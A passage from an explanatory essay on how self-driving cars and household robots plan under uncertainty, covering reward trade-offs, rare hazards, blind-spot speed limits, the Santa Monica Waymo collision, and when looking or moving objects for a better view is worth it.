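Kaelbling and colleagues assume that the designer has "a complete and correct model" of the world and a set of rewards. On a real road, the vehicle's maker usually has to choose those rewards. When Waymo's software update raised the priority of construction zones relative to other hazards, the company was in effect changing the rewards. Outsiders could read about the change because the recall required a filing.

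In Hoerger and colleagues' crowd test, a simulated robot crosses a conference hall with 300 people in it. It earns 1,000 points for reaching the far side and loses 200 for bumping into someone, 25 for yelling at people to make them back away, and 1 for each step. At any one moment, then, the reward for arriving offsets the penalty for five bumps. When everyone in the crowd was inclined to approach the robot, it bumped into 0.8 people and yelled 12 times per crossing on average. In a real hall, the people being bumped would want a say in how these outcomes are weighted.

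The discount factor is a value judgement too. Hoerger and colleagues set it at 0.97 per step, so at the start, the reward of 1,000 for arriving 77 steps later is worth only about 96 (1,000 × 0.97⁷⁷). A bump on the first step outweighs that reward, but a bump just before the end doesn't, because its penalty is also discounted.

For road vehicles, the hardest comparison is between harm to bystanders and delay to passengers. Suppose slowing down beside a parked van adds ten seconds to a trip and avoids a one-in-ten-million chance of killing a pedestrian. Slowing down is then worthwhile if preventing one death matters more than preventing ten million such delays, which add up to about 3.2 years of passengers' time. Many people would refuse to name such a figure, but a car's choice to slow down beside some vans and not others implies one.

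A more serious objection is that the sum lets a benefit to one person offset a risk to another. The passenger chose the trip and gains from the speed, but the pedestrian never agreed to the exchange and gets nothing from it. A designer can respond by capping the risk to bystanders and minimizing delay within that cap. Someone still has to choose the cap, but a regulator can check it without knowing how much the company values a passenger's time.

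But the cap has to cover everyone outside the car. The Waymo that stopped at the water on Oak Street in San Francisco avoided one risk but left other drivers to steer through deeper water. A blocked lane can also hold up an ambulance. If the software counts a stop only as lost time for the passenger, it will stop too often and in the wrong places.

### Rare disasters and missing states

Expected cost is least reliable when a very small probability multiplies a very large cost. Suppose an outcome would cost 10 million. If its probability is one in a million, it adds 10 to the expected cost of driving on, and the car should drive on rather than take a detour that costs 30. If the probability is one in 100,000, it adds 100 and the car should detour. To show with 95% confidence that the probability is below one in a million, the company would need about three million comparable crossings without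 such an event.

Sampling makes this worse. A planner that draws 60,000 states from its belief has only about a 6% chance of including a one-in-a-million event. If the sample misses the event, the planner treats it as impossible. Designers can simulate dangerous states more often and reduce their weight in the average to compensate, but they have to know which states to look for.

Some designers would rather not average over all outcomes. One alternative, conditional value at risk, averages only the worst share, such as the worst 5%. After the 95% assistant answers "shallow", driving on has an expected loss of 13.7. Deep water makes up 1.4 percentage points of the worst 5%, so the average loss within that 5% is about 274. By this measure, the car should still detour. The method gives severe outcomes more weight without assigning a higher loss to each, but it still depends on the probability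 of deep water, so it doesn't solve the problem of estimating rare events.

Leaving a state out of the model can be worse than getting its cost or probability wrong, because the belief gives the missing state zero probability and Bayes' rule can't raise it, whatever the car observes. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the water is shallow but has washed away the road underneath, which would also cost 1,000. The 95% assistant sees shallow water and says so, and software whose model includes only "deep" and "shallow" drives on. If the model included the washed-out road, with 20% for deep water and 78% for a sound road under shallow water, the expected cost of driving on after "shallow" would be about 38. The car would then detour whatever the assistant answered, so asking would have no value.

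A model's set of possible states can grow, as in *POMDP-based Object Search with Growing State Space and Hybrid Action Domain* (2026), which is about robots searching for an object. This helps when the new state is another object of a familiar kind, but it helps less with a kind of hazard that nobody has described. A designer can also add a catch-all state, "something else", and raise its probability when a detector flags unfamiliar input. It is then difficult to choose the penalty for an unknown hazard, because a high one makes the car stop for everything unusual.

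### Fixed rules and worst-case planning

These weaknesses are the main argument for simpler methods. A car can follow a fixed rule such as "do not enter water that covers the lane markings" without estimating the probability that the water is deep or the cost of a flooded car. An inspector can test whether the car obeys the rule, and other drivers can learn to expect that behavior.

Worst-case planning also uses no probabilities. It compares the largest loss each option could bring, which is 1,000 for driving on and 30 for the detour, and picks the option where that loss is smallest. For hidden road users, these planners assume the most dangerous movement still possible, whereas a belief-based planner weighs each possible movement by its probability. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) searches for the legal path of a hidden vehicle that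 would leave the car worst off even if the car responded as well as it could.

The usual reply is that whoever wrote the rule had already weighed costs and probabilities, with less information about the scene. A rule about lane markings would stop the car at a harmless film of water and let it drive into a deep dip on a road with no markings. Worst-case planning also assigns no value to asking about the flood. Even with a clairvoyant's help, the worst case is that the water is deep and the car takes the detour at a cost of 30, the same as without asking. Taken literally, the method also makes the car detour around every puddle that could conceivably be deep, so its designers have to exclude some possibilities as too remote, which is itself a rough judgement of probability.

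The strength of that reply depends on how accurate the probabilities are, and in this example underestimating the danger is worse than overestimating it. If the software reports a 2% chance of deep water when the true figure is 20%, the car drives on at an expected cost of 200, instead of 30 for the detour. If it reports 20% when the true figure is 1%, the car takes the detour at 30, when driving on would have had an expected cost of 10. The first error raises the expected cost by 170 and the second by 20. Where nobody has checked the calibration, this difference favours a wide safety margin or a fixed rule.

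A designer can also combine the two approaches by forbidding a few actions outright, such as driving into water of unknown depth, and letting the software compare the expected outcomes of the rest. The ban protects against bad estimates where a mistake would be severe. Asking about the depth is still useful if the designer specifies how reliable an answer must be before the depth counts as known.

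## Proceeding past areas the agent cannot see

The basic fixed rule for hidden areas is that a vehicle must be able to stop within the distance it knows to be clear. For a speed v, a reaction time t and a braking rate b, the stopping distance is

d = v × t + v² / (2b).

The first term is the distance the car covers before the brakes act, and the second is the braking distance. Solving for v gives the highest speed that a clear distance d allows:

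v = √(b²t² + 2bd) − bt

A car that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, can travel at up to about 9.9 m/s (22 mph) and still stop within 12 metres of clear road. With 5 metres of clear road, the limit is about 5.6 m/s (12 mph). If a wet road cuts the braking rate to 4 m/s², the limit for 12 metres is 8 m/s (18 mph). The same formula works for a warehouse robot at a blind corner, with smaller numbers.

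The rule that a car must be able to stop within the distance it can see assumes that whatever is hidden will be standing still when it comes into view. On a narrow lane, an oncoming car needs room to stop too, so two cars travelling at the same speed must each be able to stop within half the visible distance. The assumption also fails when other road users cross the car's path. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three collisions in which a larger vehicle blocked a Waymo's view of the other party. In San Francisco, a city bus hid a passenger car and a delivery truck hid a cyclist. In Phoenix, an SUV hid a car that was turning left.

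Where someone could cross, the clear distance ends at the nearest place they could step out from. Beside a line of parked cars, that may be a metre ahead, and the rule then allows about 1.6 m/s, a brisk walking pace. To go faster, a planner has to rule out some hidden road users or some of the things they might do. The methods below differ mainly in how they do that.

### Imagined road users

The most direct method is to plan for a pedestrian or vehicle that the software has made up. It goes roughly as follows:

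1. Mark every part of the map that the sensors can't see and that no detected object occupies.
2. Place an imagined road user at the edge of this hidden region, where it could reach the car's path soonest.
3. Give it a direction and a speed.
4. Plan as if it were real, and delete it if the region comes into view and is empty.

The speed chosen in step 3 matters a great deal. Suppose the hidden edge is 2 metres from the path of a car that is 5 metres long and travels at 9.9 m/s. A pedestrian who walks out at 1 m/s takes two seconds to reach the car's path, and the car covers almost 20 metres in that time. The car can get past before the pedestrian reaches its path if it is within about 15 metres of the crossing point, and it can stop if it is at least 12 metres away. It can always do at least one of these, so it doesn't need to slow down in advance.

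A child who runs out at 4 m/s reaches the car's path in half a second, during which the car travels only 5 metres. If the car is 10 metres away, it can neither get past first nor stop in time. A designer who assumes that pedestrians only walk has therefore decided, perhaps without noticing, that the car need not prepare for running children.

A car that plans as if a pedestrian is certain to step out from behind a parked van can end up slowing down at every parked van. A planner based on a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) would instead weight the possible pedestrian by the probability that one appears.

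### Reachable sets

A real pedestrian might not follow the single path imagined for them. A reachable set instead covers every position an object could occupy by a given time, under stated limits on its motion. The car is safe if its path stays clear of the whole set.

Suppose a car's sensors show 40 metres of empty side street, and then a bus blocks the view. If no vehicle there goes faster than 20 m/s, the nearest 20 metres must still be empty one second later, because a vehicle entering at the far end could have travelled at most 20 metres. After two seconds, the whole stretch could be occupied. The software keeps a record of every position where an unseen vehicle could be. At each planning step, it expands this set to allow for movement, then removes any positions the sensors now show to be empty, such as a part of the street glimpsed behind the bus. A planner without this record would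 have to treat the whole street as occupied from the moment the bus blocked the view.

In Nyberg and colleagues' tests, a hidden vehicle may travel at any speed from 0 to 20 m/s (45 mph), brake at up to 8 m/s² and accelerate at up to 3 m/s². They track its possible positions but treat its speed as unknown. Tracking its possible speeds as well would narrow the possible positions further, since a car that has stayed hidden behind a moving truck for ten seconds must be going about as fast as the truck.

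The method guarantees that the car avoids a collision only if its assumptions hold. It sets the minimum speed of hidden vehicles at zero, which assumes that none of them is reversing or coming towards the car in its own lane. More generally, Nyberg and colleagues assume that hidden road users obey traffic rules. They also assume that the car correctly detects everything in its line of sight, which is a strong assumption because detectors often make confident errors. They suggest treating a margin at the edge of the visible area as hidden too, but this would not help if the software misses an object in plain view.

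### What is reasonably foreseeable

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, sets limits of this kind for both visible and hidden road users. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano et al., 2022) describes it as a set of constraints that keep a vehicle out of situations where a collision is unavoidable. Where a car's view is limited, RSS requires it to guard only against reasonably foreseeable behaviour. For example, the car should be ready for another car that comes out of a hidden side street at a normal speed, but it need not be ready for one at three times the speed limit.

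RSS is also more careful than the basic stopping rule about the car's own motion. It assumes that the car may accelerate at a rate a during its reaction time and then brake at only a modest rate b. For a stationary object ahead, the safe distance is

d = v × t + ½ × a × t² + (v + a × t)² / (2b).

With a speed of 9.9 m/s, a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 3 m/s² and a braking rate of 4 m/s², the stopping distance is about 22 metres, compared with 12 metres under the basic rule with hard braking. RSS provides the formula but not the values to use in it, and the choice of values can nearly double the distance.

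What counts as foreseeable also depends on the place and time. A child is unlikely to run onto a freeway but may well run into the road outside a school in the morning. If a designer sets one limit for all roads, it will be too lax at the school or too strict on the freeway.

### Contingency planning

A planner that checks a single path against the whole reachable set has to find a path that avoids every hidden road user who might exist. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that this makes a car unnecessarily cautious. In contingency planning, the car follows a plan suited to the likely case while making sure it can still switch to a safe one.

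Nyberg and colleagues' planner repeats these steps every 0.2 seconds:

1. Generate 128 possible speed changes for the next part of the trip.
2. Discard any that would cause a collision even if visible vehicles move as predicted and nobody emerges. This is the "hope" condition.
3. Discard any after which the car could no longer brake safely, wherever in the reachable set a hidden vehicle turned out to be. This is the "prepare" condition.
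4. Sort the rest into groups by speed, keep the best in each group and extend it in the same way, until the plans cover five seconds.
5. Follow the plan that is smoothest and closest to the desired speed. If no plan is left, brake as the previous cycle's plan allows.

The guarantee comes from step 5. The software accepts a plan only after checking that the car could brake safely from the end of the plan's next stage, so if a later cycle finds no acceptable plan, the car can still brake safely. The guarantee holds as long as the car starts in a safe state and the reachable set leaves nothing out.

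The simulated test had a car approach the crest of a hill at 14 m/s, with a target of 15 m/s (34 mph). Its view shrank from 50 metres to 15 as it neared the top. With the test's braking rate of 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 seconds, a car at the target speed needs 25.5 metres to stop, so 15 metres are not enough. Nyberg and colleagues compared three planners, each with an empty road beyond the crest and with a stationary vehicle there:

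- A planner that ignored hidden areas kept close to the target speed and could not stop in time for the stationary vehicle.
- The same planner with a safety filter, a separate check that overrides dangerous plans, drove normally for two seconds and then braked hard, whether or not there was a vehicle. If the road was empty, it sped up sharply until the filter intervened again.
- The contingency planner slowed down before the crest, never needed the filter and stopped for the vehicle.

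The comparison shows why the planner itself must account for hidden areas. A filter added later prevents the collision but makes the car brake hard on an empty road, where a driver close behind may not expect it. The test was very simple, though, with one lane, one hill and no steering. Nyberg and colleagues report speed curves for each run but no collision rates or travel times, so the test doesn't show how the planner would perform on a busy street.

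Yang and colleagues use contingency planning with smaller reachable sets, based on how each nearby driver has behaved so far. The software starts with guessed limits on how hard a driver may brake, accelerate or swerve, and widens them whenever the driver exceeds them. The car can then leave less room for steady drivers than for erratic ones. But a steady driver's first sudden swerve can fall outside the set, unless the initial limits cover the worst case. The method also can't learn about a hidden vehicle, because the car has not seen how it moves.

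### Limits on the probability of a collision

A designer can keep the estimated probability of a collision below a chosen figure instead of ruling out every collision within the stated limits. In *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) simulate a car many times from each combination of position and speed, with pedestrians stepping out from behind a truck at random times. The share of runs without a collision is the safety probability P for that combination.

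On the road, the software looks up P. If P is above the target, the car drives normally. If it is below, the software chooses the acceleration closest to normal that satisfies

rate of change of P ≥ 0.2 × (target − P).

For example, if the target is 95% and P is currently 85%, P has to rise by at least two percentage points per second. In practice, the car usually slows down well before it reaches the truck, then accelerates once getting past is safer than stopping.

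Wang and colleagues compared this method with five others in the driving simulator CARLA, using 50 runs for each method and setting. The table gives averages over five combinations of starting distance and speed.

| Method | Runs with a collision | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' probability limit | 0.8% | 21.6 s |
| Fixed braking whenever estimated risk is above zero | 0.8% | 37.7 s |
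| Always stopping at the crossing | 4% | 29.9 s |
| Planning with reachable sets | 10.8% | 33.6 s |
| Constant speed until a pedestrian is visible | 20% | 17.7 s |
| TransFuser, a neural network trained to drive | 37.4% | 22.6 s |

The probability limit did as well as the fixed braking rule while taking 57% as long. The collisions with reachable sets are more surprising, because that method plans for the worst case and should avoid collisions altogether. Wang and colleagues attribute some of them to an inaccurate model of how the car responds to its controls, an error that cautious assumptions about pedestrians don't protect against.

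However, Wang and colleagues allowed a collision risk of 5% or 10% per crossing, which would be unacceptable on a real street. Even a setting with no collisions in 50 runs could have a true collision rate of up to about 6%. A realistic limit might be one in a million or lower, which is very hard to verify. The pedestrians in the test also appeared with the same timing that the method assumed when estimating risk, and all walked at 1 m/s. The test therefore shows how efficient the method is when its model of pedestrians is right.

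### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 am, an empty Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the collision. The car had dropped off a passenger in front of the school, turned left and was heading north at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, moved towards its front and crossed quickly between it and the SUV ahead. The Waymo braked but struck her near its right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

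The speed limit at that point was 25 mph, and a 15 mph stretch had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. NHTSA's investigation file, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), also lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" in those circumstances, including whether it kept to posted speed limits. As of September, NTSB had not determined the probable cause.

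Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo said the difference demonstrates its system's safety benefit.

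Waymo has not published the car's reaction time or braking rate, but the stopping-distance formula can roughly illustrate what these speeds imply. If the Waymo reacted in 0.5 seconds and braked at 7 m/s², it travelled about 7.4 metres between detecting the girl and hitting her at 6 mph. A human who braked equally hard but hit her at 14 mph would have reacted about 0.3 seconds later. Driving about 4 mph slower would have more than made up for that delay, since the same human could have stopped within 7.4 metres from just over 13 mph. A slower car might also have missed her without stopping, since she came from the Waymo's left and had almost crossed its path when it hit her.

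Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specializes in self-driving safety, argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a robotaxi should be compared with a careful and competent driver, who adjusts to the risks of the scene before any child is visible. Koopman considers a child stepping out from between vehicles at drop-off time an ordinary event. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports that Koopman also suggested such a driver might have taken another route. The robotaxi in this crash had a passenger to drop off at the school, so avoiding the area would have meant refusing the trip or stopping further away.

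Koopman thinks Waymo's comparison used a model like its NIEON model, which represents an unimpaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Waymo did not name the model, but if Koopman is right, the comparison could not have tested whether a human would have been more cautious before the conflict began. Scanlon and colleagues, who work at Waymo, explain that the modelled human drives as the Waymo vehicle did, at the same speed, until the conflict begins. They classify "managing occlusions" as part of avoiding conflicts, which the model deliberately leaves out to isolate reactions.

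Simulations of 16 conflicts from real fatal crashes tested how well the Waymo software reacts. It avoided 12 collisions, while a model of an attentive human driver avoided 10. A car that reacts better than an attentive human can still approach a school too fast.

It is less clear whether this car did so. The car was going 8 mph below the limit, so it doesn't obviously fit Koopman's picture of a robot that drives at the posted limit until it detects a hazard. But it had just made a turn and may have been speeding up. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, which would show what the girl was doing before she emerged. It might also show how many other children were nearby.

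In June, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD, a newer model of a careful driver developed with Delft University of Technology. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) presents the research behind it. Waymo says ReD can anticipate risks and avoid conflicts as well as react to them. Such a model could test Koopman's claim if it set its own speed as it approached the queue. Waymo's announcement does not include such a result for Santa Monica.

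The collision also shows how much a planner's guarantee can depend on the assumption that hidden road users follow the rules. Police said the girl had crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. A planner that prepares only for pedestrians at crosswalks could have driven past the queue at 17 mph without violating its guarantee.

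### How much speed worst-case planning costs

The fixed braking rule in Wang and colleagues' test took 16 seconds longer than the probability limit, but this is weak evidence for the common objection that worst-case planning makes cars too slow to be useful. The rule applied the same braking force to a tiny risk as to a large one, whereas other planners calculate how fast the car can safely go.

How much time the car loses by slowing down depends mostly on how close the hidden area is to its path. At the hill in Nyberg and colleagues' test, 15 metres of clear road allow a speed of about 11.3 m/s. Driving 50 metres at that speed takes about one second longer than at the target speed of 15 m/s. Contingency planning makes the slowdown smoother, but the car still has to be slow enough at the crest to stop for a stationary vehicle, which justifies the one-second delay.

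The objection is much stronger beside parked cars. If a child could run out from any gap at any moment, the only speed that rules out a collision is close to zero. Some residential streets are lined with parked cars, and a car that crept past all of them would be too slow to be useful as transport and would hold up everyone behind it. No planning method removes this problem, because a child could run out closer to the car than its stopping distance. The designer has to exclude some of the ways a child could run out from the worst case or accept a small probability of hitting one.

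A car can still be cautious where a child is most likely to be. Driving at 12 mph instead of 25 adds about ten seconds over 100 metres past a school, compared with about eight minutes over 5 kilometres of parked cars. The car needs only a map and a clock to determine that it is near a school at drop-off time.

Even when the car can't stop in time, the lower speed makes a collision less severe. Suppose a child steps out 4 metres ahead, and the car again reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s². A car travelling at 25 mph hits the child at full speed, before the brakes act, while one travelling at 12 mph has slowed to about 7 mph when it hits the child.

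## Moving to get a better view

Slowing down gives a car more time to react to a child behind a parked van, but it doesn't show whether a child is there. To find out, the car has to move to where it can see behind the van. This is called active perception, which means moving the sensors, the body or objects in the scene to perceive better.

In *Active Perception* (1988), Ruzena Bajcsy, a roboticist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed that a machine should choose its next measurement. Most research on machine perception at the time analysed whatever images came in. "We do not just see, we look," Bajcsy wrote. The machine would search for the steps that minimize a loss while gathering the most information. An ordinary camera counts as active in this sense if the robot moves it for a purpose.

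A robot can also examine objects by touching them. In *Active Perception and Exploratory Robotics*, Bajcsy (1989) argued that a camera generally can't show whether two touching objects in a pile can be separated, so the robot has to push or lift one to find out.

A robot can put the idea into practice with a loop:

1. List the viewpoints, touches or pushes within reach.
2. For each one, predict what the sensors might show and how probable each result is.
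3. Work out the belief after each result, and score the option by its expected benefit minus its cost.
4. Carry out the best option.
5. Update the belief with the new data.
6. Decide whether to look again or to act.

When the options are camera positions, researchers call this next-best-view planning. The usual measure of benefit is the expected fall in entropy, which expresses how spread out a belief is:

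H = −Σ b(s) × log₂ b(s)

Two equally likely states have an entropy of one bit, four have two bits, and certainty has zero. The expected information gain of a view is the entropy now minus the average entropy afterwards:

gain = H(now) − Σ P(o) × H(after o)

where P(o) is the probability of each result o.

### The most informative view and the most useful one

Suppose a household robot has to microwave soup in a white bowl. The robot believes there is a 50% chance the bowl is milk glass, a 25% chance it is enamelled steel and a 25% chance it is stoneware, an entropy of 1.5 bits. View A, of the bowl against a lamp, shows whether light passes through it, which separates glass from the other two. View B, of the rim, shows whether there is bare steel.

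View A identifies the object as glass half the time. Otherwise, steel and stoneware remain equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, down from 1.5, so view A provides 1 bit of information. View B identifies the object as steel a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the probability is two thirds for glass and one third for stoneware, which is 0.92 bits of uncertainty. The average is 0.69 bits, so view B provides only about 0.81 bits.

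But the robot should act differently only if the bowl is steel. Suppose heating a steel bowl has a penalty of 100 and pouring the soup into another bowl has a penalty of 10, in invented units.

| | Information gain | Expected cost afterwards | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No look | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| View A | 1 bit | 5 | 5 |
| View B | 0.81 bits | 2.5 | 7.5 |

After view A, the robot pours the soup into another bowl half the time, because the first bowl could still be steel. View B always shows whether this is necessary, so it is the better choice, but a robot that maximizes information gain would choose view A.

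The robot can also use this saving, called the value of information, to decide when to stop looking. It should stop when the penalty for another look is greater than the saving. If each view carries a penalty of 6, view B is worth taking and view A is not. Once view B has ruled out steel, no further look can save anything, even though the robot still doesn't know whether the bowl is glass or stoneware. A robot programmed to look until the entropy fell below 0.5 bits would keep looking without any benefit.

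The benefit of a look has to include the benefit of any later looks it makes possible. Walking to a doorway may reveal nothing in itself, but it lets the robot look into the next room.

### Edging forward at a blind junction

At a blind junction, a car may have to move into the path of traffic to see that traffic. Suppose a parked truck blocks the view to the left. The truck's corner is level with the edge of the crossing road and 3 metres to the left of the car's camera, and the middle of the nearest lane is 2 metres beyond the edge. When the camera is 2 metres short of the edge, it can see 6 metres along the middle of that lane. Moving forward 1 metre adds 3 metres of view, and moving another half metre adds 6 more, for a total of 15 metres.

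If the camera sits 2 metres behind the front bumper, though, the bumper is by then 1.5 metres into the road, in the path of a car in the middle of the lane. At 10 m/s (22 mph), that car would arrive 1.5 seconds after coming into view. A camera on the bumper would give the same view before any part of the self-driving car entered the road.

*Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (Zhang and Fisac, 2021) describes a planner that lets a car edge forward only while it has an escape. The planner treats a hidden vehicle as an opponent that moves in the worst possible way. Before each move, it checks that the car could still brake in time, accelerate clear or return to its lane, wherever the hidden vehicle might appear. Stopping inside the junction doesn't count as an escape, because other traffic could hit the car.

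In CARLA simulations, the car approached a T-junction where parked trucks hid part of the oncoming traffic. In one run, another vehicle came into view late enough that the car accelerated through the junction ahead of it. In a second run, the other vehicle appeared earlier, so the car stopped before the junction, let it pass and then drove on. A comparison planner that did not account for what the car would see on the way froze before the junction.

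The new planner also overtook a slow truck on a two-lane road. It dropped back to see past the truck, then moved into the oncoming lane while keeping the option to return. When an oncoming vehicle appeared early, the planner returned to its own lane. Like the agent that listened for the tiger, the planner gets no bonus for gathering information. The tests were a handful of simulated scenes with perfect detection, so they show that the method can work but not how often it would fail on a real street.

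Some planners also steer the car off its normal path to see around an obstacle. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) objects that expert human drivers usually keep to their path at junctions where their view is blocked. A car that swings out for a better view may also be harder for other drivers to predict.

A view can also go out of date. *Active Visual Perception* (2025) counts an observation as useful only if it is still valid when the vehicle acts on it. A gap in traffic, for example, may close within two seconds. The same survey describes a roadside laser scanner linked to a self-driving system at a test track. Such a sensor could show the crossing road to the car before the car enters it.

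Moving closer for a better view can sometimes cause the accident the robot is trying to avoid. A car could measure the depth of floodwater by driving in until the water reached its doors, but by then it might be afloat. If the robot can't undo a move made to get a better view, the planner should penalize that move as heavily as proceeding.

### Moving objects out of the way

Some objects are hidden from every camera position, so a robot has to move whatever covers them. Roboticists call this mechanical search. In a task from *CaP-X* (2026), for example, a robot has to find a lime under one of three upside-down cups. If the lime is equally likely to be under each cup, lifting one gains on average about 0.92 of the 1.58 bits needed to locate it, while moving the camera gains nothing.

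Crowded shelves make it harder to tell whether to move the camera or the objects. *Map Space Belief Prediction for Manipulation-Enhanced Mapping* (2025) points out that search methods with a fixed camera can move objects unnecessarily, because the target may already be visible from another viewpoint. Next-best-view planners, by contrast, usually assume a static scene.

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Decomposed Visibility for Efficient Active Exploration of Cluttered Scenes*, trained a network to estimate what each kind of action would reveal. The software divides the shelf into small cubes. If a cube has been visible in a share φ of the n views since the last push, the expected change from one more view is

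2φ(1 − φ) / (n + 1).

For a cube visible in half of four views, this is 0.1. After nine views it is 0.05, so the robot has less reason to take another view as views accumulate. The network, trained on simulations of many pushes seen from 98 viewpoints, predicts the corresponding figure for a push. The robot adds up each figure over all the cubes and either takes another view or pushes, whichever has the larger total.

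On the most cluttered simulated shelves, the system's reconstruction matched the actual scene 11.3% better than a leading earlier method's did, and each step ran 13.2 times faster. On a real robot, the system found 79.2% of the objects hidden at the start.

Early on, the formula can undervalue taking another look. A cube hidden in the first two views scores zero, although a third view might show it. Lee and colleagues report errors below 10% only with five or more views, but their planner may push after two. The comparison also covers only visibility, not the chance that a push will knock over a glass or bury the object the robot is looking for.

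One precaution is to limit what a robot may do while it is still looking. Tanaka, Stephenson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Gated Task and Motion Planning with Vision-Language Models*, had a simulated robot make chicken soup in a kitchen where the ingredients were behind closed doors. During the search, the robot could open doors and pick things up, but it could not heat or sprinkle anything until a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, judged that the robot had found what it needed. This keeps the robot from spoiling the food before it has a workable plan, but the robot could still drop an egg while moving it to see what is behind it.

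### When looking makes the robot worse

A better view helps only if the robot can act on it. In *Look Before You Act*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a separate module to π0.5, a vision-language-action model. The module moved the camera on the arm's wrist to a more informative position before π0.5 took over. The table gives success rates in 40 simulated tasks and in tests with real arms, where other objects partly or mostly hid an apple.

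| Test | No look | Look, no retraining | Look, with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, standard starting positions | 96.8% | 48.0% | 96.6% |
| Simulation, randomly shifted starting positions | 46.3% | 11.5% | 72.7% |
| Real arms, hidden apple | 35 of 90 | 17 of 90 | 83 of 90 |

Without retraining, the robot performed much worse when it looked first. The model had learned from demonstrations that began with the arm in its usual place, but looking left the arm and camera in unfamiliar positions. To retrain it, Geng and colleagues had the robot look, moved the arm to a nearby point early in a recorded demonstration and replayed the rest. They kept the runs that succeeded, which were 87% of those in simulation.

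Another version was trained from the same arm positions but with the ordinary camera view, to check whether the retrained model had done better merely because it started closer to the goal. On one group of ten tasks, this version succeeded 54.6% of the time, compared with 78.2% for training with the informative view and 58.0% for training with random views. The information in the view therefore seems to matter, as well as practice at starting from odd positions.

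With the standard starting positions, looking first did not help, even after retraining. The system looks once before every task, whether or not anything is hidden, and doesn't look again if something later blocks its view. It therefore lacks the last step of the loop, which is deciding whether another look is worthwhile.

A camera that moves separately from the arm avoids part of the problem. In *SaPaVe* (2026), a robot with a fixed head camera and wrist cameras succeeded in 52% of trials on average, while one with a movable head camera succeeded in 75%. Most of the gain came from two of the six test conditions, where success rose from 28% to 72% and from 24% to 68%. A robot with a movable camera still has to learn when to look, and it can't learn this by copying a teacher that already sees everything.

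### Exploring until the robot can answer

To tell someone whether the dishwasher is open, a household robot has to find the kitchen, look at the dishwasher and recognize when it has seen enough to answer. In *Explore until Confident*, Ren, Clark and colleagues (2024) built a system for questions like this, with up to four possible answers each. It uses a vision-language model to suggest directions worth exploring and a map to record where the robot has been.

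The obvious stopping rule is to wait until the entropy of the model's answer is low. This worked badly, because the model often gave a confident answer while the robot faced an empty wall. Ren and colleagues therefore also ask the model how relevant the view is, and score each answer as

relevance × (probability − 1).

Suppose the model gives "open" 90% and "closed" 10%, and the threshold is −0.5. When the robot faces a wall, the relevance is 0.05 and the scores are −0.005 and −0.045, so both answers stay in the set. When it faces the dishwasher, the relevance is 0.9 and the scores are −0.09 and −0.81, so "closed" drops out. The entropy is the same in both views, so a rule based on entropy alone would treat them alike. The robot stops when only one answer has stayed in the set through every view.

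Conformal prediction sets the threshold using 300 practice searches. Each search counts as one case, and its score is the lowest the right answer received at any point. The guarantee therefore covers the whole search, provided new homes and questions resemble the practice ones.

In 200 simulated test searches, the system needed about 71% of the allowed steps to reach 58% success, while a rule based on relevance alone needed 85% of the steps. Calibration saved steps, but many answers were still wrong, mostly because the model misread a relevant view. In one trial with a real robot, the camera showed a sign with the floor number, and the model still gave the wrong floor.

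Newer systems do much better on the same set of questions. *EmbodiedBrain* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.6% correct answers using about 20% of the allowed steps, compared with 58.4% and 52% for the earlier system. The robot's vision-language model points to its next destination on an overhead map and chooses which images to keep. Without the stored images, accuracy fell to 73.8%. The vision-language model is also newer, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better exploration.

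### Endless looking and repeated errors

A robot can search forever if no view could settle the question. *Memory-Centric Embodied Question Answering* (2025) uses the common safeguard of stopping the robot when its confidence passes a threshold or it reaches a step limit. Stopping at the limit doesn't improve the answer.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, tested how a robot handles unclear questions, such as one about a pillow that doesn't specify which pillow. They kept the robot's start and target the same and changed only the question. Success in reaching the target fell from 77% to 61%, and the average number of camera frames rose from 36 to 51. Among 100 successful searches, the unclear wording made 44 longer and 40 shorter, so the robot also stopped searching too early. Of the 500 questions that volunteers wrote for the study, 32% were ambiguous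 or lacked necessary information.

Looking at more pillows can't reveal which one the user meant. By the stopping rule, the robot should stop looking at once, even though its uncertainty is high, and consider asking the user. If the object it needs isn't there, it should give up. In Tanaka and colleagues' kitchen, when the instruction called for a carrot and there was none, the robot could halt after its search instead of making the soup without it.

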